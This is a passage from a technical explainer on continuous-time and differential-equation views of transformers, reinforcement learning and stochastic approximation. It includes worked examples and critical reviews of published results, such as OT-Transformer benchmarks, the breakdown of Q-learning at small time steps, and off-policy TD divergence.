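where G is the loss as a function of the final state. If a one-number state starts at 0 with G = ½(x − 3)² and T = λ = 1, it stops at 1.5, halfway to the target. Without the penalty, infinitely many rules of motion are optimal, some of them with long and winding paths, because the loss depends only on where the state ends. (The clustered phases that Isobe and colleagues found look nothing like a straight line, but their attention weights are fixed, and their penalty is on the weights instead of the speed.)

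Kan and colleagues use this solution to bound how far the outputs for two examples can differ. The difference is at most

(B·‖X₁(0) − X₂(0)‖ + c·‖y₁ − y₂‖) / (1 − c), with c = T·B²/λ,

provided c is below 1. B is the most that the output layer can stretch a vector. With T = λ = 1 and B = 0.5, changing an input by one unit moves the output by at most 0.67. Small amounts of noise should then do little damage, and a new input that resembles a training example should get a similar answer, which is the case for better robustness and generalisation.

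The theory describes the trained model less closely than this suggests. The optimal rate of change in the proof depends on the correct answer y, which isn't available when the model is in use. The proof also assumes the best possible f, while training finds some set of weights for a particular stack of blocks. The condition on c can be strict. In the experiment on handwritten digits, T = 1 and λ = 0.01, so B would have to be below 0.1. The bound on test loss also contains a term of order N^(−1/d) for N examples in d dimensions. For images of 784 pixels, halving that term would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples, unless the images occupy a set of much lower dimension.

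### How large is the improvement?

On text, the first version of the paper reported these test losses:

| Experiment | Parameters, baseline and OT-Transformer | Best loss during training | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT, Shakespeare by character | 10.65 and 6.16 million | 1.47 and 1.44 | 2.68 and 1.44 |
| GPT-2, Shakespeare by word | 123.7 million each | 4.91 and 4.87 | 5.18 and 4.96 |
| GPT-2, OpenWebText (9 billion tokens) | 123.7 million each | 3.20 and 3.02 | 3.21 and 3.03 |

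The OT-Transformer's headline result is a 46% lower final loss on nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, with 42% fewer parameters. Most of that gap arises because the baseline was trained for too long. The baseline's loss fell to 1.47, then climbed to 2.68 as it memorised the small dataset. According to the comments in nanoGPT's own settings file, of which Hugging Face's *train shakespeare char* is a copy, users should expect this and save the model only when its validation loss improves. The project's GitHub instructions accordingly give 1.4697 as the result. The OT-Transformer's best loss is about 2% lower than the baseline's, which is still notable because it used fewer parameters and did not overfit.

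For GPT-2, Kan and colleagues report a 9.3% lower final loss in the NeurIPS version of their paper, up from 5.6% in the first version. The first version's baseline was weak. Its loss was 3.21 and the OT-Transformer's was 3.03, both higher than the figure of about 2.85 that nanoGPT's documentation on Mintlify gives for the same architecture and dataset. Each of the two models was also trained only once.

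The small OT-Transformer has fewer parameters than its baseline but uses roughly six times as much computation, because it sends each token through its five blocks ten times, while the baseline makes one pass through six wider blocks. The GPT-2 version makes ten passes through a stack as large as its baseline's. With the same amount of computation, a baseline could be larger or train for longer, so these results don't show that the method is more efficient overall.

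Experiments on other tasks help separate the effect of the loop from that of the penalty. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 96.8% with the loop alone, and to 97.1% with the penalty added. On film reviews, the penalty mattered more. The baseline reached 83.9%, while the looped model broke down in training without the penalty, reached 82.7% with a very weak one, and reached 84.6% with the normal one. Those are the best accuracies during training, and at the end of training the baseline and the OT-Transformer both scored 83.7%. In a test on 3D shapes, looped models broke down until the penalty was strong enough. The evidence that the penalty stabilises looped models is therefore better than the evidence that it improves their accuracy.

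In their conference slides, Kan and colleagues report testing robustness directly by adding kinds of noise that were absent from training, such as missing points in 3D shapes and random replacements in text. They report much better results than the baseline's when the noise was strong.

A sharper test of the straight-line prediction would be to run the trained model with a single step. If its states moved in straight lines at constant speed, one step would give the same output as ten, and the extra computation would be unnecessary. With T = 1, a single step is an ordinary pass through the stack. Kan and colleagues used 8 to 20 steps and left the use of fewer to future work.

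The N-ODE Transformer, a 2020 design that turns each block into its own ODE, has worked less well. In the original tests, it did worse than an ordinary transformer at judging whether a binary sequence had an even or odd number of ones, and the same kind of penalty did not help on sequences longer than eight bits. When Kan and colleagues trained it to tell cats from dogs, its final accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 77.6% for the baseline and 79.0% for their own model. They suspect that the abrupt change of rule between blocks defeats the purpose of the penalty.

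### Computing many layers at once

Normally a layer can't start until the previous one has finished, which limits how much a deep network gains from extra processors. Simulations of physical systems have the same problem with time steps, and numerical analysts have developed methods for computing the steps in parallel. *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* (Jiang, Cyr and colleagues, 2026) applies one of these, a multigrid method, to the layers of a transformer.

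Suppose a network has eight layers, four on each of two processors. The second processor starts from a guess of the first processor's output, so both can work at the same time. A coarse network with half as many steps, each twice as long, then runs from end to end to estimate the error in that guess. The processors correct their states and repeat the cycle. The same procedure solves the adjoint equation backwards, where one cycle is often enough.

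This method relies on the ODE less than it might seem, because the iteration aims to compute the ordinary output of the original network, with h = 1. The coarse network has to be a reasonable approximation for the corrections to work well, which is easier if neighbouring layers are similar. A poor approximation requires extra cycles but does not change the model.

Stopping after a few cycles leaves an error that pushes the gradients in a consistent direction instead of averaging out. This does little harm early in training but slows progress closer to a minimum. Jiang and colleagues therefore check periodically, for example every 500 batches, whether another cycle still reduces the error. If it doesn't, they add cycles or go back to computing the layers one after another. With this safeguard, they report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training for BERT, GPT-2, image and translation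 models, and speed-ups that grow with depth. Because training may return to serial computation, the speed-up may apply to only part of a run.

### Starting from a coarser network

Training a coarser network can also replace some of the training of the full one. In *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers*, Lauga, Chaumette and colleagues (2025) split a 12-block language model with 22 million parameters into two 6-block models, one with the odd blocks and the other with the even ones. They trained each for 100 steps, transferred the result back to the full model, and trained the full model for one step. After 35 rounds, they trained only the full model. Averaged over six runs, the method reached the same training loss as ordinary training with 44% fewer arithmetic operations.

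For an ODE with many fine steps, one could copy each coarse layer's weights to its neighbour. Lauga and colleagues found that a dozen layers were too few for this, because copying would erase too much of the difference between layers. They instead moved each neighbour's weights only a quarter of the way towards the new weights.

The comparison uses plain stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW or a similar optimiser. Those optimisers keep a running average of past gradients, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to carry this average between the coarse and full models. The saving may therefore not extend to practical training.

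### Running the layers backwards

Backpropagation needs the state at every layer, so training software stores them all on the way forward. For ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers, this takes about 22 gibibytes for a batch of 128 ImageNet pictures, a hundred times as much memory as the weights themselves. A neural ODE can avoid the storage by solving its equation backwards from the output. Sander and colleagues tried the same on residual networks, using the approximation

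x_n ≈ x_{n+1} − (1/L)·f(x_{n+1}, θ_n).

The backward step is approximate because it evaluates the update at the later state, since the earlier one is no longer available. For the cooling coffee, each forward step multiplies the state by 1 − h and each backward step multiplies it by 1 + h. After ten steps of 0.1 in each direction, a starting value of 1 comes back as 0.904. With a hundred steps of 0.01 in each direction, it comes back as 0.990. With h = 1, the forward step produces zero, so the starting value cannot be recovered.

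Sander and colleagues prove that the error also shrinks like 1/L in residual networks whose updates stay bounded and respond to the state at a bounded rate. In practice, training with the backward method failed for a ResNet-101, already fairly deep by ordinary standards, on ImageNet, but succeeded for much deeper networks. In one experiment, they trained very deep networks whose layers shared weights, then let the weights differ and continued training with the backward method. This improved test accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

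Heun's method reduces the depth required. It takes a trial Euler step, then takes the actual step using the average of the rates at the trial step's start and end. With ten steps forward and ten back, it recovers the coffee's starting value as 1.00025. In a network, this extra accuracy depends on neighbouring layers being similar. Sander and colleagues confirmed that networks using Heun's method needed fewer layers to train successfully than those using Euler's.

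### Weights that vary continuously with depth

Sharing one set of weights across all layers makes a network perfectly smooth in depth, but usually hurts its performance. According to Sander and colleagues, neural ODEs with shared weights had only matched ResNet-18, a small residual network, on ImageNet. Zhong and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers tended to perform worse as their layers shared more weights.

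Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural ODE Transformers*, let the weights change smoothly with depth instead. A small network takes the depth t as input and produces the attention and feed-forward weights at that depth. Each weight matrix is in effect a mixture of fixed matrices, in proportions that vary with t. The model can therefore have any number of layers without a new set of weights for each.

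Tong and colleagues report that their model performs comparably to or better than ordinary transformers on several datasets and model sizes. So smoothness in depth need not make a language model worse, at least at the scales they tested, even though ordinary training often doesn't produce it. After training, a user can choose a new step size, which sets the number of layers, and fine-tune the result as an ordinary transformer.

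The learned weights are also relevant to the particle models of attention. The eigenvalues of the attention matrices tended to grow with depth, so tokens interacted more strongly in the later layers. When Tong and colleagues simulated 40 particles under attention alone, the particles formed clusters if the weights were constant, but not if the weights grew as they had in the trained model.

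## Reinforcement learning as the time step shrinks

Much of reinforcement learning deals with physical systems that are already continuous in time, whereas for a trained transformer someone has to invent the family of deeper networks that might approach an ODE. A robot's limbs obey differential equations whether its controller acts 10 or 1,000 times a second, so the robot's motion has a limit as the time step shrinks, but the learning algorithm may not. Q-learning, one of the most widely used families of methods, breaks down at small time steps, and the continuous-time equations show why.

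### From the Bellman equation to the HJB equation

Suppose an agent picks an action a, holds it for a short time δ and then picks again. The state follows dx/dt = f(x, a), and reward arrives at the rate r(x, a), so one step earns about r(x, a)·δ. Later rewards lose value at a discount rate ρ, which makes the discount factor for one step e^(−ρδ). The Bellman equation is then

V(x) = maximum over a of [ r(x, a)·δ + e^(−ρδ)·V(x + δ·f(x, a)) ].

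For small δ, e^(−ρδ) is about 1 − ρδ, and the value at the next state is about V(x) + δ·V′(x)·f(x, a), where V′ is the slope of V. Putting in both approximations and dropping terms in δ² gives

V(x) = V(x) + δ · maximum over a of [ r(x, a) + V′(x)·f(x, a) − ρV(x) ].

V(x) cancels, and dividing by δ leaves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation:

ρV(x) = maximum over a of [ r(x, a) + V′(x)·f(x, a) ].

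The equation has the same form as a rule for valuing an asset, in which the interest on the asset's value, on the left, must equal its current income plus the growth in its value.

With noise, the state follows dx = f(x, a) dt + σ dW, and one step adds a random kick of typical size σ√δ. Kicks up and down are equally likely, so their effect through the slope of V averages to zero. Their effect through the curvature V″ does not. It averages ½V″ times the mean squared kick, which is σ²δ and therefore of the same order as the other terms. The HJB equation gains one term:

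ρV(x) = maximum over a of [ r(x, a) + V′(x)·f(x, a) + ½σ²·V″(x) ].

If the state has many coordinates, V′ becomes a gradient and V″ a matrix of second derivatives. Solving the equation on a grid soon becomes impossible as the number of coordinates grows, because the grid, like Bellman's tables, gets too large.

### A problem with an exact solution

One of the few cases that can be solved by hand has linear motion and a quadratic reward. Let

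dx = (−0.5x + a) dt + 0.3 dW, with r(x, a) = −½(x² + 0.1a²) and ρ = 0.1.

Left alone, the state drifts back towards zero like the cooling coffee, but at half the speed and with random disturbances. The agent can push it back faster, at a cost. The HJB equation is

0.1·V = maximum over a of [ −½(x² + 0.1a²) + V′·(−0.5x + a) + 0.045·V″ ].

The bracket is largest where its derivative with respect to a is zero, at a = 10V′. A reasonable guess for the value function is V = −½Px² − c, with P and c still to find. Then V′ = −Px, V″ = −P and the best action is −10Px. Both sides of the equation must agree for every x, so their x² terms must match, which requires 10P² + 1.1P − 1 = 0, or P ≈ 0.266. The constant terms give c = 0.45P ≈ 0.120. The solution is

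V(x) = −0.133x² − 0.120, with best action a = −2.66x.

The noise lowers the value by 0.120 everywhere but has no effect on the best action.

### Why Q-learning breaks down

An agent needs f to choose actions using V, but a reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't have it. Q-learning avoids this problem by learning Q(x, a), the total reward from taking action a in state x for one step and acting optimally afterwards. Once the agent has learned Q, it picks the action with the highest Q in its current state.

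In the example, Q for a small step δ is approximately

Q(x, a) ≈ V(x) − 0.05·(a + 2.66x)²·δ.

At x = 1, doing nothing for one step therefore costs about 0.354δ compared with the best action. The value itself stays near −0.25 however small δ is. A neural network that approximates Q has to represent this large common part and the tiny differences between actions at the same time. Suppose its error is at most 0.0025, or 1% of the value at x = 1:

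| Time step δ | Cost of doing nothing for one step | As a share of the value | How far the chosen action can be from the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 14% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0035 | 1.4% | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.00035 | 0.14% | 10 |

The best action at x = 1 is −2.66, so at δ = 0.001 the agent may push hard in the wrong direction, even though its estimate of Q is accurate to 1%.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that this happens in general. If the motion is deterministic and the value function smooth, then for any fixed policy, Q equals V plus a term of order δ for every state and action. In the limit, Q no longer depends on the action, so there is no continuous-time Q-function to learn. The theorem assumes a discount factor that keeps the planning horizon fixed in physical time, so the result isn't caused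 by the shrinking horizon that an agent would have if it kept the same discount factor per step as its steps shrank.

The American researcher Leemon Baird had described the collapse informally in 1994 and proposed a remedy called advantage updating. The agent learns V and the rescaled advantage

A(x, a) = (Q(x, a) − V(x))/δ

as separate functions. In the example, A tends to −0.05·(a + 2.66x)², which is −0.354 for doing nothing at x = 1, whatever the step size. Baird tested the method only on a linear-quadratic problem.

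### Making the whole algorithm independent of the time step

Tallec and colleagues turned Baird's idea into deep advantage updating, a method for deep networks. One network outputs V, and another outputs a score for each action. The method computes each action's advantage A by subtracting the score of the action the policy would choose, so the policy's action has zero advantage. Without that constraint, V could shift by an arbitrary amount and A could offset the shift, leaving Q unchanged, and the offset in A could grow like 1/δ.

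Exploration also needs a correction. The common ε-greedy scheme takes a random action with probability ε at every step and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. At a thousand steps per second, the random actions change so quickly that their effects average out. Tallec and colleagues prove that the path then approaches a deterministic one. In the example, with ε = 0.1 and random actions that average zero, the agent would behave like one that always plays 0.9 × (−2.66x), so the random actions would not help it explore. Tallec and colleagues instead use noise that persists over a fixed physical time, so each random push lasts long enough to move the agent somewhere new.

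The learning rates must also shrink in proportion to δ. If they shrink faster, learning stops in the limit, and if they shrink more slowly, the weights can blow up within an arbitrarily short physical time.

The experiments compared deep advantage updating with DQN on the cartpole task, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions, and with DDPG on the other four tasks, where actions vary continuously. Both standard methods used a correctly scaled discount factor. The results are averages over five runs.

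| Task | Time steps | Returns with the standard method | Returns with deep advantage updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 to 0.0005 | more erratic at small steps | similar at all steps |
| Cartpole | 0.01 to 0.0005 | too noisy to judge | too noisy to judge |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.01 to 0.001 | varied with the step | similar at all steps |
| Ant | 0.05 to 0.002 | fell as steps shrank | similar at all steps |
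| Half-Cheetah | 0.05 to 0.002 | fell as steps shrank | also varied with the step |

The continuous-time analysis predicted a failure and led to a repair that clearly worked on three of five tasks. Tallec and colleagues suggest that the problem on Half-Cheetah arises because this two-legged running robot can get stuck moving on its head or back. The value function may jump at the boundary between these ways of moving, but the theory assumes that it is smooth. Even the pendulum has such a boundary, between states from which it can swing straight up and states from which it must first swing back and forth to gather speed.

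### Exploratory control and the q-function

Tallec and colleagues proved their results for motion without noise. For noisy systems, most recent work builds on exploratory control, a framework that Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou published in 2020. The agent's policy is a probability distribution over actions, and the state moves with the average of f over that distribution. This is the same averaging that makes ε-greedy exploration ineffective. The reward includes λ times the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, to keep the distribution from shrinking to a single action.

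With this bonus, the maximum in the HJB equation becomes a smoothed maximum, and the best policy has a density proportional to

exp( [ r(x, a) + V′(x)·f(x, a) ] / λ ),

provided the noise doesn't depend on the action. In the worked example, this is a bell curve with mean −2.66x and variance 10λ. The bonus adds a constant to the value function but leaves the average action unchanged. For λ = 0.01, the actions have a standard deviation of about 0.32.

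Jia and Zhou built a form of Q-learning on this framework in 2023. Their q-function, with a small q, is the limit of Baird's rescaled advantage:

q(x, a) = r(x, a) + V′(x)·f(x, a) + ½σ²·V″(x) − ρV(x).

It measures how fast the agent gains or loses, relative to V, while it takes action a. Computing q from this formula requires f and σ. To learn it from data instead, Jia and Zhou use the process

M(t) = e^(−ρt)·V(x(t)) + ∫ e^(−ρs)·(r − q) ds, with the integral running from 0 to t.

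If V and q are correct, M is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value, given everything up to now, equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. This holds because the discounted value changes on average at the rate e^(−ρt)·(q − r), and the integral cancels that change. An algorithm can therefore adjust its estimates of V and q until M has no predictable drift.

Checking this takes more than one test, because M's changes must be uncorrelated with everything the agent could have known beforehand. In practice, researchers pick a few test functions and require M's changes to be uncorrelated with those. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that performance depends on which functions are chosen, and that this choice is largely made by rules of thumb.

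*Continuous Q-Score Matching* (Hua, Gu and Tang, 2025) keeps an ordinary Q-function by changing the problem so that the agent can't switch actions instantly. The action follows its own SDE, and the agent controls the drift, with a penalty proportional to the drift squared. Under suitable conditions this is a KL penalty, like those used in the reward fine-tuning of diffusion models. Since the present action persists for a while, Q still depends on it in continuous time, and the best drift points in the direction in which Q increases fastest. This formulation suits trading, where changing a portfolio quickly costs money, better than it suits problems where the action is a switch that is either on or off. Hua and colleagues also caution that the most common test function, the gradient of Q with respect to the network's weights, isn't enough to guarantee the martingale condition.

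### When noise swamps the learning signal

Martingale methods are harder to use than the standard recipe, which is to make the temporal-difference error small. This error is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation along one observed step:

TD error = r·δ + e^(−ρδ)·V(next state) − V(x).

Fitting V by minimising the average squared error fails at small time steps when the system is noisy. The part of the error due to a mistake in V is proportional to δ, while the random part, σ·V′·√δ times a random draw, shrinks more slowly as δ decreases.

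At x = 1 in the example, the random part contributes 0.0064δ to the average squared error. If the estimate of V violates the HJB equation by 0.1 per unit of time, that violation contributes only 0.01δ². The random part's contribution is 6.4 times as large as the violation's at δ = 0.1 and 640 times as large at δ = 0.001.

Noise that added only a constant to the loss would not change which V minimises it, but the term it adds depends on V′, so an algorithm can reduce the loss by making V flatter. As δ goes to zero, the sum of squared errors over a fixed stretch of time tends to a positive value for the correct value function, but to zero for a flat one, whatever the rewards are. In the limit, minimising the squared error would therefore produce a flat value function, which contains no information.

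Standard Q-learning avoids this bias by treating the value of the next state as a fixed target when it computes the gradient, but each step still provides very little information. In the example, detecting the violation of 0.1 takes at least 0.64/δ steps, or 640 steps at δ = 0.001. Because each step lasts δ, the physical time required is about the same for every step size.

### How large is the discretisation error?

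Continuous-time methods still depend on the time step in practice, because the data arrive in steps. In *Discretization Error from Regularized Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time Stochastic Control*, Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026) point out that algorithms such as Jia and Zhou's replace integrals with sums over observed steps, and so implicitly solve a discrete Bellman equation. A policy proportional to exp(q/λ) is then the same as one proportional to exp(Q/(λδ)). This is the usual policy in "soft" Q-learning, with the temperature λ, which sets how random the policy is, multiplied by the time step δ.

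How the temperature scales with δ still matters a great deal. In the example, a soft policy with a fixed temperature of 0.001 has an action variance of 0.1 at δ = 0.1 but 10 at δ = 0.001. Multiplying the temperature by δ keeps the variance the same at every step size.

Pham and colleagues prove that if an agent learns the best entropy-regularised policy for steps of length δ, and then uses it in continuous time, it falls short of the true optimum by at most about

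C·λ·|log λ| + C·λ^(−N)·δ·|log δ|,

where N is the number of dimensions of the action and C doesn't depend on λ or δ. The first term is the price of acting randomly, and the second is the discretisation error. A smaller λ reduces the first but increases the second. The best compromise is λ = δ^(1/(N+1)), which makes the total error about δ^(1/(N+1)), apart from logarithms. For a single action variable, halving the bound takes steps a quarter as long. For a robot with six motors, it takes steps 1/128 as long.

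This is an upper bound, and the real error may be much smaller. The proof assumes that noise affects every direction of the state and that the action doesn't change the noise. One of its supporting estimates requires strong discounting, which in the worked example would mean a discount rate of at least 2 instead of 0.1.

A different approach is to change the equation that the agent solves. Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Optimal-PhiBE*, keep the HJB equation but replace the unknown f(x, a) with the average observed change per unit of time,

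(average next state − x)/δ,

and estimate the noise term in a similar way from squared changes. The result is a partial differential equation that an algorithm can solve from trajectories alone. It avoids having to identify the true continuous motion, which discrete data often can't do. For example, a point that moves straight towards the centre of a plane and one that also makes a full turn around the centre between observations produce exactly the same data.

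Under smoothness assumptions and sufficient discounting, this method has an error of order δ, and versions that use several successive observations reach higher orders. Zhu and colleagues compare it with the ordinary Bellman equation on linear-quadratic problems. With a single state variable and f = Ax + Ba, the new equation's error in the action rule is at most about ρ·|A/B|·δ. The ordinary equation's error does not go to zero with ρ, and it grows when the reward depends strongly on the state and only weakly on the action.

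Without discounting, the new equation gives exactly the optimal policy at any step size for which the problem remains well posed. In the case of one state variable, this is because estimating the motion from steps of length δ multiplies A and B by the same factor, and the optimal undiscounted policy depends on A and B only through their ratio.

Applying both equations to the worked example with δ = 0.1 shows how much difference this makes:

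| Equation the agent solves | Best action | Extra cost if the agent acts continuously |
|---|---|---|
| HJB equation with known f | −2.660x | 0 |
| PDE-based equation | −2.659x | almost 0 |
| Ordinary Bellman equation | −2.26x | about 1% |

The ordinary discrete equation gives the rule −2.26x, whose actions are 15% weaker than those of −2.66x, the best rule for an agent that acts continuously. For such an agent, the error raises the loss by only about 1%, because the increase grows with the square of the error. If the agent instead holds each action for 0.1 time units, the best rule is about −2.29x, because the state moves towards zero while the action lasts and a full-strength push would be too strong. In that case, −2.26x is almost optimal, and −2.66x raises the loss by about 1%. A designer whose robot will act at the same rate as in training should therefore prefer the discrete equation,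 even though the robot's motion is continuous.

### Does learning take longer with smaller steps?

Shorter steps also mean more decisions, which might slow learning. Guarantees for reinforcement learning often bound the regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning. Some bounds grow quickly with the number of decisions per episode. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026) cites one whose leading term contains the fourth power of that number, so steps ten times shorter would multiply the bound by 10,000.

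They show that this growth can be avoided under suitable conditions. The same scaling that makes the differences between actions hard to detect also makes the loss from each mistake small. In the worked example, an action that is off by d loses 0.05·d²·δ per step. An episode of length T has T/δ steps, so the total loss is 0.05·d²·T for any δ. If the agent's error d shrinks like 1/√k after k episodes, the loss in episode k shrinks like 1/k, and the total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

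Blanchet and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves nearly this rate with constants that don't depend on δ. It estimates the motion from data, assuming that f is linear in its unknown parameters and that the noise is constant, and then works backwards from the end of the episode. The constants can grow exponentially with the physical length of the episode, and Blanchet and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable under their general conditions. They measure the agent's regret against the best policy for the stepwise system, so it leaves out the discretisation error that Pham and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues study. The algorithm still needs more computation as the steps shrink.

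### Tests with irregular time steps

Any practical advantage of continuous-time methods should appear when the time between decisions varies, since their equations apply to steps of any length. Nguyen tested this on four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. For the running cheetah, the time steps ranged from 0.002 to 0.03 seconds, mostly short with occasional long ones.

The older continuous-time methods were Jia and Zhou's q-learning and CPPO, a continuous version of the popular method PPO. The discrete-time methods included PPO itself and two that reuse old data, SAC and TD3. CT-SAC is Nguyen's own method. The table gives average returns over 12 runs, with the best settings found for each method:

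| Task | q-learning | CPPO | PPO | TD3 | SAC | CT-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 349 | 175 | 236 | 730 | 702 | 935 |
| Walker | 120 | 52 | 130 | 386 | 680 | 1,036 |
| Humanoid | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 73 | 387 |
| Quadruped | 339 | 160 | 214 | 523 | 423 | 960 |

Both older continuous-time methods did worse than SAC and TD3 on all four tasks, despite conditions that should have favoured them. CPPO did no better than PPO, its closest discrete-time counterpart, on any of them. However, q-learning clearly beat PPO on the cheetah and the quadruped, and CPPO came close to SAC in a separate stock-trading test.

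Nguyen blames the martingale conditions, which tie V and q together in one difficult optimisation problem, and proposes learning them in turn. With V held fixed, the algorithm estimates q from the average change in V over short steps, and the noise largely averages out over a batch of data. It then has to improve V. The usual update, which sets V to the maximum of Q over actions, barely changes V when the steps are short. Nguyen instead uses

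new V(x) = V(x) + τ · maximum over a of q(x, a),

with a smoothed maximum in CT-SAC. The number τ is a step size of the algorithm and has nothing to do with the time between decisions, so progress doesn't stall as δ shrinks.

In the worked example, an agent that starts with P = 0 and uses τ = 0.1 gets P = 0.1, 0.179, 0.227 and 0.251 in its first four updates, approaching the correct value of 0.266. These updates are themselves Euler steps along an ODE whose state is the value function. Nguyen proves that the method converges to the optimum as τ and δ both go to zero, provided τ shrinks faster than δ.

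In practice, CT-SAC uses one network for the sum V + q. Ordinary Q is approximately V + δ·q, so the main change is that the differences between actions no longer shrink with the time step. This is the same basic remedy as Baird's. At x = 1 in the example, doing nothing scores 0.354 below the best action for any time step.

CT-SAC had the highest return on every task, and its policies also did best when Nguyen evaluated them with regular time steps. On the humanoid, CT-SAC scored 405 in that test and SAC scored 77. Multiplying SAC's rewards by the length of each step, a simpler way to account for irregular timing, did not bring its performance up to CT-SAC's level.

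The same repair had mixed results when Nguyen applied it to TD3. Returns rose from 386 to 597 on the walker and from 2.3 to 337 on the humanoid, but fell slightly on the cheetah and the quadruped. The comparison also leaves out deep advantage updating, which already keeps the differences between action values from vanishing. Without that baseline, one can't tell how much of CT-SAC's lead comes from the new way of updating V and how much from the rescaling that Baird proposed in 1994.

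## Learning rules as steps along a differential equation

A learning rate, such as Nguyen's τ, sets how far each update moves the numbers an algorithm is learning. As the learning rate shrinks, the sequence of updates can approach a differential equation, whatever the network's depth or the time between an agent's decisions.

### How a noisy update follows its average

Learning algorithms usually work from one sample or a few samples at a time, so their updates are noisy:

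x_{n+1} = x_n + α_n·H(x_n, Y_{n+1}).

Here x_n is the current estimate, Y_{n+1} is the new data, H is the correction computed from them, and α_n is the learning rate. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced rules of this kind in 1951 under the name stochastic approximation. Q-learning and minibatch training of neural networks both have this form.

Let h(x) be the average of H over the data. Each update is then an Euler step of size α_n for the equation dx/dt = h(x), plus noise that averages to zero. In 1977 the control theorist Lennart Ljung turned this observation into a method of proof, the ODE method. One studies the differential equation, which has no noise, and carries the conclusions over to the algorithm.

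An algorithm can estimate an average by moving its estimate towards the nth number by a fraction 1/n of the gap. The estimate is then exactly the mean of the numbers so far. If the true mean is m, the corresponding ODE is dx/dt = m − x, which also describes coffee cooling towards temperature m. The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are the lengths of time each update covers in the ODE, and they add up to about 7.5 units after a thousand numbers and 14.4 after a million.

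*Interacting Stochastic Systems with Agent-Based Sampling and Connection-Based Reinforcement* (2026) lists the classical conditions for the method:

- h responds to the estimate at a bounded rate;
- the learning rates have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum;
- the noise averages zero given everything that came before, and its variance grows no faster than the square of the estimate;
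- the estimates stay bounded.

The infinite sum lets the ODE's time run forever, so the algorithm can't stop short of its goal. The finite sum of squares limits the total variance of the noise, so late noise can't push the estimate far. The fractions 1/n meet both requirements. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the sum of squares is infinite, and the estimate in the example would keep fluctuating around m by about 23% of the standard deviation of a single number.

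If the conditions hold and every path of the ODE settles at the same stable point, the estimates converge to that point with probability one. The ODE doesn't give the speed of convergence. In the example, the ODE shrinks an initial error in proportion to 1/n, but the actual error shrinks only like 1/√n because of the noise.

The hardest condition to check is usually that the estimates stay bounded. Vivek Borkar and Sean Meyn showed in 2000 how to get it from a second ODE, which describes the first one seen from very far away:

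dx/dt = h_∞(x), where h_∞(x) is the limit of h(cx)/c as c grows.

If every path of this equation returns stably to zero, the estimates stay bounded. In the averaging example, h_∞(x) = −x, so the condition holds.

Borkar and Meyn's theorem doesn't allow for correlated noise, which arises in reinforcement learning because an agent's next situation depends on its present one. According to *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the theorem's noise assumption holds for Q-learning with a table of values and for very few other cases. That paper extended the theorem to correlated data, but required strong limits on how much the data can vary. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) replaced those limits with a form of the law of large numbers. For learning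 rates proportional to 1/n, the data's running averages need only converge to their long-run values.

*Commit to the Bit* (2026) already uses a special case of this result to prove that a new reinforcement learning method converges. The newest work, *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), derives the missing convergence rates for correlated data when the average update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together.

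### An estimate that diverges at every learning rate

Temporal-difference (TD) learning changes the estimated value of a state in proportion to the TD error. When there are too many states for a table, the simplest remedy is to describe each state x by a feature φ(x) and estimate its value as θ·φ(x). The update is then

θ ← θ + α·[ r + γ·θ·φ(x′) − θ·φ(x) ]·φ(x),

where the square bracket is the TD error, written with the discount factor γ.

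A two-state example, which Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, credit to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, shows how this can go wrong. The features are 1 and 2, so the estimated values are θ and 2θ. The first state leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so the correct value of θ is zero. If the algorithm updates only at the first state, the rule becomes

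θ ← θ + α·(2γ − 1)·θ, with the ODE dθ/dt = (2γ − 1)·θ.

For γ above ½ the estimate grows exponentially from any starting value except zero. Each update raises the first state's value towards the second's, but the two share θ, so the second state's value rises by twice as much. For γ = 0.9 the ODE grows tenfold in 2.88 units of time. The algorithm does the following:

| Learning rate α | Multiplier per update | Updates until θ has grown tenfold | Learning rate × updates |
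|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 30 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.008 | 289 | 2.89 |
| 0.001 | 1.0008 | 2,880 | 2.88 |

The ODE itself diverges, and smaller steps only make the algorithm follow it more closely. With learning rates of 1/n, θ still grows like n^0.8. If the learning rates had a finite sum, θ would stop growing, but the algorithm would also stop learning.

An agent that follows the policy it is evaluating can't update only at the first state, because it also visits the states that come next. This problem arises in off-policy learning, where the data come from a different policy. In Sutton and colleagues' full version, the agent moves left or right at random but estimates the value of always moving right. Moving right from either state leads to the second state. The algorithm ignores left moves and gives right moves double weight. With θ = 10, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a right move from the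 first state adds 1.6 to θ and one from the second subtracts 0.8. The two moves are equally common, so θ diverges, and the average ODE is dθ/dt = 0.2θ.

If the agent really always moved right, it would soon make all its updates in the second state. The ODE would be dθ/dt = −0.4θ, and the estimate would shrink to the correct value. If all right moves have equal weight, the estimate diverges whenever more than a third of them start from the first state.

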